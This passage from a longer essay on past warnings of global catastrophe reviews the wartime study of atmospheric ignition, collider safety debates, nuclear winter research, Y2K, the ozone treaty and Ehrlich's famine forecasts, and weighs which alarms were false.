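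gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. σ is the target area one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over all collisions. The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice. For σ they used 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the full size of the nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, more than 100 billion degrees, each nitrogen nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV every millionth of a second.

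The losses come from electrons. In air this hot, atoms break up into nuclei and electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, and an electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it. Ordinary air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and the burning air cools.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". If it fell below 1, a fire could spread and threaten life on Earth. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it shrinks as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. They called this margin "disquieting".

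But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The alpha particles from the fusing nitrogen would travel about 57 metres before they stopped, so they would carry their energy out of any smaller fireball. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would need 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. The three physicists thought at most 1 percent of the energy would. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

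They found another safeguard in case someone did build a bomb that big. Radiation leaving a very large fireball would collide with hot electrons and take energy from them. This extra loss would put the fire out within a few hundred metres.

Still, they wrote that the air might conceivably burn in "some other less simple" way, and they called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

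### How later physicists checked the answer

Bethe (1946) had sounded more confident in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, as the US Navy prepared to test atomic bombs at sea. He wrote that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". He argued that a bomb's casing and other inert parts weigh many times more than its nuclear material and absorb much of the heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star contains the same elements at about 20 million degrees, yet its nuclear reactions take millions of years and would have to be at least 10¹⁴ times faster to count as an explosion.

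A star can burn slowly without going out because its radiation takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot water in a cold ocean would lose its heat almost at once. Bethe admitted that scientists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, so he treated the comparison as supporting evidence.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists who used it the purpose of the measurements. Nitrogen turned out to be less reactive than LA-602 had assumed.

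The fear returned in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, published an article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe". The US government asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to look into it. The lab's director replied in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion, about seven times the size of the largest ever set off, in air far more reactive than real air. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. The staff also failed to ignite a simulated sea made entirely of heavy water, which contains the common form of hydrogen that burns most easily. Batzel called a self-sustaining fire in the air or sea "completely impossible".

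Ord accepts the physics but is not convinced that the wartime scientists handled the risk well. They worked in secret, so nobody outside could check their calculations, and they had strong reasons to want the bomb to go ahead. He also points to a later mistake at Los Alamos, where scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the yield was three times what they expected.

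An error of that size could not have set fire to the air. By the figures in LA-602, heating a large enough ball of air would take at least 28,000 megatons, about 1,900 times what Castle Bravo released. But the mistake showed that some of the world's best physicists could overlook an important reaction, the kind of oversight that LA-602 could not rule out.

German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction might continue out of control. Speer remembered that Hitler disliked the idea that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule, though he sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

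### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes the nuclei of gold atoms together at almost the speed of light. A reader named Walter Wagner wrote to Scientific American, concerned that the collider might create a black hole. The magazine printed a reply from Frank Wilczek, a leading particle physicist, who did not find this credible.

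Wilczek, an expert, was trying to calm the fear of black holes that an outsider had raised when he mentioned a different danger. He wrote that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider would produce strangelets, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson relates in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but journalists were soon asking whether the machine was safe.

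Protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called up quarks and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, and some physicists think large enough lumps of such matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged. It could absorb them, grow, and attract more, until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm.

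Strangelets could cause a disaster only if they existed, lasted long enough to meet other matter, had a negative charge and could be made by the collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* quotes an assessment of each condition: the existence of strangelets is conceivable, stable lumps are unlikely, theory strongly favours a positive charge, and RHIC was exceedingly unlikely to make any.

Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) considered black holes, strangelets and the possibility that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state. Such a change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The physicists wrote that established physics "firmly excluded" all three.

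### The argument from cosmic rays

The best evidence that colliders are safe comes from the Moon, and it requires little knowledge of strangelets. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, many of them nuclei, and some have far more energy than any collider can produce. They have been hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it, for more than four billion years. If such collisions could destroy a world, the Moon should have disappeared long ago.

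This argument has a gap. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out moving slowly and settle into the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it made would move forward very fast and might break apart before it could stop.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Arnon Dar and two colleagues tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would move slowly enough for stars to collect them. The stars would then turn into strange matter and explode, and astronomers would see far more exploding stars than they do. Dar and his colleagues concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

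They admitted that someone could always invent a hypothesis to get around the evidence. For example, if strangelets stopped growing just before they reached the mass of the Earth, every star could have a strange core the size of a planet without anyone noticing. They considered this absurdly convenient but could not disprove it by looking at stars.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) described other ways the cosmic-ray argument could fail. He noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had acknowledged, in a revised version of their paper, that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could make all such evidence worthless. His criticism did not apply to the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

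The dispute returned in 2008, before the start of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. By then it was harder to rule out that a collider could make a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that Wilczek's reasons for ruling it out had seemed sound in 1999, but advances in string theory later undermined them.

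In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), CERN's reviewers therefore relied partly on a different argument, that dangerous stable black holes would already have destroyed stars or other bodies in space. Other stable black holes would grow so slowly that the solar system would end before anyone noticed an effect. RHIC's results had also strengthened the case against strangelets. Both colliders ran for years without harming the planet.

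### When the safety argument may be wrong

Wilczek's mistake about black holes shows why a very small calculated risk can mislead. Suppose experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Their figure is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that people also need to allow for the possibility that it is not. They used this formula:

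P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. The vertical bar means "given that".

In their example, the experts' figure is one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

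The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the experts calculated. Almost all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

The first row below is this example, and the others show what happens when the numbers change.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in a million |
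| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

In a talk at Oxford, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). People can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from a number that small, because the chance that someone made a mistake is much larger.

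Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite research suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical journal papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

They divide possible flaws into three kinds: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or someone may have miscalculated. The Castle Bravo team at Los Alamos left a reaction out of its model. The scientists who underestimated the ozone loss from aircraft exhaust in 1971 used a wrong reaction rate in theirs.

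The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if there is a flaw. In the second row of the table, a different guess for this number makes the overall risk about 500 times smaller. Someone could also use the formula to cast doubt on the safety of almost anything, such as a new kind of toaster. Ord and colleagues answer that the correction matters only when the stakes are enormous and the calculated risk is tiny.

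People can also reduce the risk by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, as in the fourth row. For example, the physicists at CERN had lost one of their reasons for thinking that a collider could not make a black hole, but they still had the evidence from the stars.

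### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Bethe ended his 1946 article by warning of atomic war, which he considered an "immeasurably greater" danger than a burning atmosphere. The hydrogen bomb made that danger much worse. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell described what such a war would do in a radio talk called "Man's Peril", using the testimony of scientists and military strategists. Russell wanted scientists to make an authoritative statement about the danger, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*.

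*The Einstein-Russell Manifesto* appeared on 9 July 1955, a few months after Albert Einstein signed it and died. All but two of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. The signatories wrote that "the best authorities are unanimous" that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

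The signatories were mainly afraid of radioactive fallout. The Castle Bravo test had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. They had heard that it was now possible to build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. They acknowledged that nobody knew how far the dust from many such bombs would spread.

This is a clear case of eminent scientists warning of human extinction, and some of them had relevant expertise. Hermann Muller had discovered that X-rays cause genetic mutations, and Joseph Rotblat had studied the Bikini fallout. But the scientists were describing a worst case. They wrote that none of the experts called the worst results certain, and they gave no calculation of how everyone would die.

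Fallout would have been unlikely to reach everyone at deadly levels, because much of its radioactivity disappears quickly. As a rough rule, the dose rate falls to a tenth each time the fallout's age increases sevenfold. A dose rate of 100 units one hour after the explosion would fall to about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. People who could shelter for a few weeks, or who lived far from the targets, would have had a much better chance of surviving.

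### From ozone loss to nuclear winter

In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied another way a war might harm people far from the fighting. Nuclear fireballs, like aircraft engines, produce nitric oxide. The committee considered a war with 10,000 megatons of explosions, which could produce about 50 million tons of the gas.

The committee calculated that the Northern Hemisphere might lose 30 to 70 percent of its ozone, and the Southern Hemisphere somewhat less. This was far worse than most forecasts for aircraft or CFCs. But the committee expected the layer to largely recover within several years and humanity to survive. Later estimates of the loss were lower, partly because the superpowers replaced many of their largest warheads with smaller ones, whose fireballs do not rise as high.

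In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks set out to update the ozone calculations and realised that burning cities and forests would also produce huge amounts of smoke, which might block out the sun.

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) calculated in *Nuclear winter* how soot from a nuclear war could affect the climate. Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, and no rain falls at that height to wash the soot out. They found that a war of several thousand megatons could leave the interiors of continents below freezing for months, even in summer. Even 100 megatons might have a severe effect if the bombs set fire to cities.

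A companion paper by twenty scientists, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harte and colleagues, 1983), dealt with the consequences for living things. Its lead author was Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist who made the famine forecasts. The scientists wrote in the summary that the human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below" and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

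They were discussing what might happen if the cold and darkness spread to the Southern Hemisphere, which they said "now seems possible". They thought it more likely that a war would kill off much of the Earth's wildlife. According to a longer passage, which also appears in *Message of the late President Andropov to IPPNW*, almost any realistic war between the superpowers was "likely" to cause extinctions at least as severe as those at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. The passage adds that there might eventually be "no human survivors in the northern hemisphere", but it describes the extinction of all humans only as a possibility.

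The warning from Ehrlich and colleagues is a stronger example than Y2K or ozone for sceptics who want to show that experts have overstated the risk of extinction. They were biologists writing in one of the world's leading journals, and a summary of the paper describes its conclusions as the consensus of a scientific meeting. But they did not say that extinction was likely, even after a nuclear war. Their warning has not been tested, because there has been no such war, and people who survive a dangerous period cannot tell from their own survival how dangerous it was.

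The astronomer Carl Sagan, who co-wrote both papers, estimated that some 500 trillion people were still to be born if humanity lasted about ten million years, as long as a typical successful species, and its population stayed the same (Sagan, 1983). By that measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions, which is why Sagan cared so much about the difference.

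### Less cold, but more hunger

Turco and colleagues had used a simple model of the atmosphere with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly, no seasons, and no oceans to warm the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported in the magazine Foreign Affairs that more realistic models produced much milder and shorter cooling. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

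Thompson and Schneider wrote that scientists could now assign "a vanishingly low level of probability" to the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original work. They still thought that a war could seriously damage harvests, including in countries that took no part in it.

Research since then has again suggested that the cold would last longer. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that sunlight would heat the soot and lift it higher, where it could stay for years. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues combined such results with models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan.

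These would be by far the worst disasters in history, but more than a billion people would survive even the larger one. Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed themselves, though they might have to cope with refugees and would lose most of their trade. The figures depend on how people respond, for example on how much livestock grain they eat themselves. Ord still considers extinction through nuclear winter "a live possibility", because nobody knows exactly how cold it would get or for how long.

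The biggest disagreement is about the soot. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, so the climate would hardly change. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulation had modeled an area with too little to burn. No one can settle this by experiment, since that would mean burning down a modern city, and there are few useful measurements of smoke from the fires in Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Germany.

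In 2025 the National Academies, the successor to the body that had studied ozone fifty years earlier, published a report requested by Congress on the environmental effects of nuclear war. Its committee traced the effects from the explosions to the fires, smoke, climate and food supply. It found large uncertainties at every step, especially in how much of a modern city would burn and how high the soot would rise. The committee did not estimate the chance of human extinction. It recommended collecting better data on fires and having several research groups run their models on the same imagined wars and compare the results.

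## Averted disaster or false alarm: what happened after the warnings

Nobody can test a warning of nuclear winter without fighting a nuclear war. The warnings about Y2K and ozone depletion are also hard to judge, because people acted on both. The year 2000 passed without disaster and the ozone layer is still there, but those outcomes alone don't show whether the warnings were baseless or people prevented the harm by heeding them.

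Suppose a town raises its flood wall after an engineer's warning and stays dry for ten years. The wall may have saved it, or the river may never have risen high enough to flood it. The townspeople could find out by looking at a similar town downstream that built no wall, or by using rainfall records to calculate how high the water would have come.

For Y2K, researchers can compare countries that prepared early with countries that did not. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists cannot compare countries in the same way and have to simulate a world that kept using CFCs.

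### What failed in January 2000

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), two months after the date change. It had heard of hundreds of computer faults, none of which had caused serious disruption. Americans had spent about $100 billion on the problem, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion, and the committee judged the spending necessary.

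The true number of faults was certainly higher, because companies and governments had no reason to advertise them. The committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body created with United Nations backing, although reliable news services had described incidents there. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) gives a rough breakdown of the faults by severity. At a conference of Y2K managers in late January, Umpleby heard that 80 percent of failures had been insignificant, 16 percent had briefly interrupted a service and 4 percent had interrupted one significantly.

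Many of the faults were comic. A customer in New York State was billed $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte's Y2K teams, collected these and dozens of others for his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). A mistake in the Pentagon's own Y2K repair left it unable to process any intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours.

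The worst case in Thomas's list went unnoticed for months. A computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Some women with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further tests. The mistake was discovered when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

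Specialists had badly overestimated the danger from embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, or one chip in 100,000, which was at least 2,000 times lower. The lower rate was also a prediction, since nobody counted the chips that failed after midnight.

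John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K preparations, said in an interview that most chips turned out not to use the date at all. A government newsletter printed the interview with Barrett's *Y2K Bug Doesn't Infect NS/EP Telecommunications* (2000). The chips in an airport's runway lights, for example, passed information to a computer that controlled the lights, and only that computer needed the date. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the industrial controllers in its factories and found that about 83 used dates. Only three or so of those had a fault, or 0.4 percent of all the controllers tested.

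These results show that the people who expected collapse were wrong. The repairs do not excuse them, because Ed Yourdon and Gary North had predicted disaster on the assumption that programmers could not finish in time, and the programmers did finish the important work. It is harder to judge the warning that serious harm would follow if nobody made repairs.

### The countries that started late

Italy seemed to show what happened to a country that prepared little for Y2K. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the alarm before 2000, made it his main example in *The Y2K scare* (2005). Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Yet Italy had no more trouble than Britain or the United States. Quiggin argued that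 if countries that did little fared as well as the others, most of the money the others spent was wasted.

The result also puzzled people who had worked on the problem. Soon after the date change, the press report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quoted Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley in an international Y2K group, as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts". According to the same report, Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had expected so many disruptions that the government would have to declare martial law.

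Defenders of the repairs reply, among other things, that Italy had done much more than outsiders realised. When its newly appointed coordinator began checking with important utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby thinks that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and suppliers for some time without telling the government. Motorola, for instance, paid for technical support that kept Italian paging and radio networks running over the New Year.

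Spending figures support this. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, as a crude measure of how much computer equipment it had. Thomas reproduces three of the results:

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Per telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 |

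By this measure Italy made half the American effort in 1999. The gap over the whole decade was wider, since Americans had started years earlier, but Italy had not ignored the problem. Bulgaria is a better example for the critics. Its spending on the same index was $2, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), and it had no disaster either.

Late starters also got more for their money. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Experts expected the price to pass $4 as programmers became scarce, but better software tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also skip systems that others had already found to be safe. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding that there was no problem.

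Quiggin rejected this reply, writing that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each country would still have had to check its own. This objection is weak because many of the devices were identical. Umpleby reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern, which balance loads in electricity grids, water networks and pipelines. Once an engineer had tested one model, everyone who owned it could use the result.

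But Quiggin also asked a better question, which was why Australia had not waited and used other people's results, as Italy did. Somebody had to test the lifts first, and big banks with millions of lines of code could not have left the work until 1999. Koskinen said the US federal government started in 1995 and was still making repairs in the middle of 1999. But a smaller country could probably have delayed work on many of its less important systems.

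Some countries set their computers' clocks back instead of repairing them. The calendar repeats every 28 years, so a computer set to 1972 gets the weekdays of 2000 right, including the leap day. The Senate committee wrote that most fixes outside the United States were like this and would need permanent repairs later. Elsewhere, people ran equipment by hand. Engineers in Russia and Ukraine did this at power stations whose automatic controls had Y2K faults, while American and European specialists helped them repair the essential equipment.

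Poorer countries also had less to repair, since much of their machinery had gauges and switches instead of digital controls. John Hamre, the American deputy defence secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts might have assumed the rest of the world used computers the way Americans did. Quiggin rightly called this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, but it may well hold for Bulgaria.

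Nearly every country with many computers made some repairs, so we cannot use the comparison between countries to work out what would have happened with none. The comparison does show that American and British specialists were poor judges of the danger abroad.

### Was the money wasted?

Small businesses in the United States provide a cleaner comparison. They used the same kinds of computers as everyone else, but many had planned to do nothing. Few reported any trouble in January. The president's council on Y2K suggested that they had fixed their problems quickly and told nobody, citing surveys in which over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K faults that the public never noticed. Quiggin concluded that "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then repairing it, had worked for most small firms.

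He never recommended this for everything. He supported vigorous repairs to critical systems that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, but objected to treating every other machine with the same care. In a later essay, *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, and the discussion below it, he recalled sitting on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports, where the official advice included checking whether the microwave ovens were ready for 2000.

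But the small firms' good luck depended partly on other people's work. They relied on power companies, telephone companies and banks that had repaired their own systems, and software companies often gave them free fixes. Their experience is good evidence that the last and least important repairs achieved little, but not that the first repairs achieved little.

Some of the evidence about Y2K is more direct, because engineers could turn a machine's clock forward and watch what happened. At a Swedish nuclear power station in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor because they could not recognise the date. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory in Michigan, the security system would not let anyone in or out. British officials discovered that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Engineers could learn from such failures what an unrepaired system would do, without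 needing another country for comparison, but they could not see what would happen if thousands of systems failed on the same night.

Quiggin argued that by the middle of 1999 people had enough evidence to stop the repair work. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed by mid-1999, so doubling the number of critical failures still gave zero. This reasoning holds only if the later failures would resemble the earlier ones. But the early failures were mostly in programs that handled future dates, such as accounting software, and Gartner expected failures of embedded chips to peak at the New Year. Even if Quiggin was right, stopping in mid-1999 would have saved only the money not yet spent.

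He is more convincing about why nobody wanted to stop. A manager who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for saving money and most of the blame if something broke, perhaps in court. A manager who repaired everything ran no such risk, since a quiet New Year would look like success. Koskinen and the Senate committee had the same incentive, which is a good reason to be cautious about their verdicts but doesn't prove them wrong. Joe Weiss, an electricity specialist, told an annoyed member of the audience at Umpleby's conference, "We did not know that it would work. We thought it would work."

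The cost is uncertain. Koskinen thought the world had spent about $200 billion, while other estimates went up to $500 billion. Organisations would have spent some of this money anyway, because many replaced old computers two or three years early instead of repairing them. No government seems to have seriously studied the costs and benefits. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its official account of the programme was 17 pages long.

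The repairs to banks, payrolls, hospitals and power systems were probably worth making, but much of the other work probably wasn't. Koskinen said that without the work of the last two years "the world as we knew it would end". He explained that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened, banks would have struggled to calculate what they were owed, wages would have gone unpaid, and telephones and some power systems would have gradually deteriorated. Umpleby thought that many people might have died from chemical or nuclear accidents or the failure of city services. Both believed in the danger, and they described serious harm, perhaps leading to collapse in places, but not the end of humanity.

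### The ozone layer without a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the 1990s, which would have let chlorine keep building up in the stratosphere. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned it into a near-total ban, which took effect in 1996 in industrial countries and in 2010 in developing ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

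*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and similar chemicals and production had grown by 3 percent a year. In the model, the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds could affect one another. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole, which now closes each summer, lasted all year, and the Arctic had severe losses too.

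In the simulation, ozone collapsed much later over the tropics. It stayed constant in the lower stratosphere there until about 2053, but had almost gone by 2058. Air over the tropics was rising faster and cooling as it rose, until it was cold enough for the reactions on particles that destroy ozone over Antarctica. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

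These losses are much larger than the ones chemists had warned about before they knew of the ozone hole. In the simulation, ozone loss by 2020 had already exceeded the highest loss they forecast for 2050. If the later model is roughly right, the early warnings, which some people cite as an exaggerated scare, underestimated the possible loss.

*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) added plants to the simulation. Ultraviolet light damages plants, and damaged plants absorb less carbon dioxide. By the last two decades of this century, plants and soils in the simulated world held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon than they would with the treaty. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much ultraviolet light slows plant growth. The missing carbon added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, enough to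 warm the world by another 0.5 to 1 °C.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Without the treaty, both effects together would have made the world about 2.5 °C warmer by 2100, according to Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance*. Adding the warming expected under current policies would bring the total to more than 5 °C.

The simulations are best read as a worst case for a world that never changed course. In them, CFC production grows 3 percent a year from 1980 to 2065, ending at about twelve times its starting level. Long before then, people would have noticed that they burned within minutes on a summer's day, and would presumably have acted. Young himself hoped that the world would never have reached the state he simulated, according to Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*. But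 CFCs last for decades, so a ban in 2030 or 2040 would have come too late to prevent a great deal of damage.

Even this worst case does not imply human extinction. A loss of 67 percent would leave the equivalent of about one millimetre of ozone, compared with 2.5 millimetres over Manila. Nobody has lived permanently under so little, but people could protect their skin. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will spare Americans born between 1890 and 2100 about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it. That benefit is enormous, but it is spread over two centuries in a country of more than 300 million people.

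The threat to food is more worrying. Near the end of the simulation, plants were taking up only 15 percent as much carbon as they would have with the treaty, Young told Eos, an Earth science magazine. He called such a world "catastrophic for human health" and for vegetation (University of Exeter, 2021). Harvests would not necessarily have fallen by the same proportion as carbon uptake, however, and farmers could have moved to hardier crops or grown some food under glass, which blocks most of the harmful light. With 5 °C of warming as well, terrible famines and the collapse of some states would have been plausible, but human extinction would have required something else to go wrong.

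The ozone layer is recovering, as scientists expected if governments banned CFCs. An international panel that reviews the evidence every four years projected in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The recovery supports the theory that CFCs caused the depletion, because otherwise there would be no reason for ozone to increase as they disappeared. The evidence that action averted serious harm is therefore much stronger for ozone than for Y2K.

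### The famines Paul Ehrlich predicted

By contrast, Paul Ehrlich's forecast can't be defended on the grounds that action averted the disaster, because he said action would not prevent it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He also doubted that India would ever feed itself.

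Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, mainly in Cambodia, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but the world's death rate fell. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and within a few years the country needed little imported grain. Food shortages poorly explain even the famines that did occur. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost farm labourers their wages, so they could not afford food.

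Ehrlich's defenders often credit the Green Revolution, the spread of new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain when fertilised and watered. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been developing the wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966. This crash programme was therefore already under way when Ehrlich wrote that none could work. It was a response to hunger and to warnings made before Ehrlich's.

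In 2003, the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin also simulated a world without action, in this case one without the new crop varieties. They estimated that by 2000, crop yields in developing countries would have been about 20 to 24 percent lower, and people there would have eaten 13 to 14 percent fewer calories. Families already short of food would have suffered far more malnutrition and many early deaths. But farmers would have planted more land, prices would have risen, and the shortfall would have been much smaller than the one Ehrlich described. Much of it would also have come in the 1980s and 1990s, when the new crops were more widely used. The new crops therefore explain part of the difference between his forecast and what happened, but probably not most of it.

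Some people would have died if governments had taken Ehrlich's advice. He endorsed a proposal to stop sending food to countries he considered beyond help, including India, which had just come through two severe droughts with the aid of American grain.

In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the book by pointing to the many millions who had since died of hunger and related diseases. Hunger did persist, but Paul Ehrlich had forecast a sudden increase in deaths in a particular decade. He did not predict extinction, either. One scenario in the book ends in a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors, but he offered the scenarios as illustrations of what might happen.

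### How many alarms were false?

Y2K, ozone and famine are famous cases, and anyone can choose famous cases to suit an argument. Steffen Foss Hansen, a Danish environmental scientist, and Joel Tickner, an American public health specialist, tried to be more systematic in their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings.

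They searched the writings of people who think that governments regulate too readily, and asked experts on risk, for examples of false alarms. This produced 88 cases. They counted a case as a true false alarm only if a government had acted to prevent a harm and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. Only four of the 88 met this test:

- In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread.
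- American regulators tried to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, in a way that turned out not to apply to people.
- Governments restricted the use of radiation to preserve food, out of concern for the health of people who ate it.
- American officials prepared for the return of a maize disease that had ruined much of the 1970 harvest, and it did not come back.

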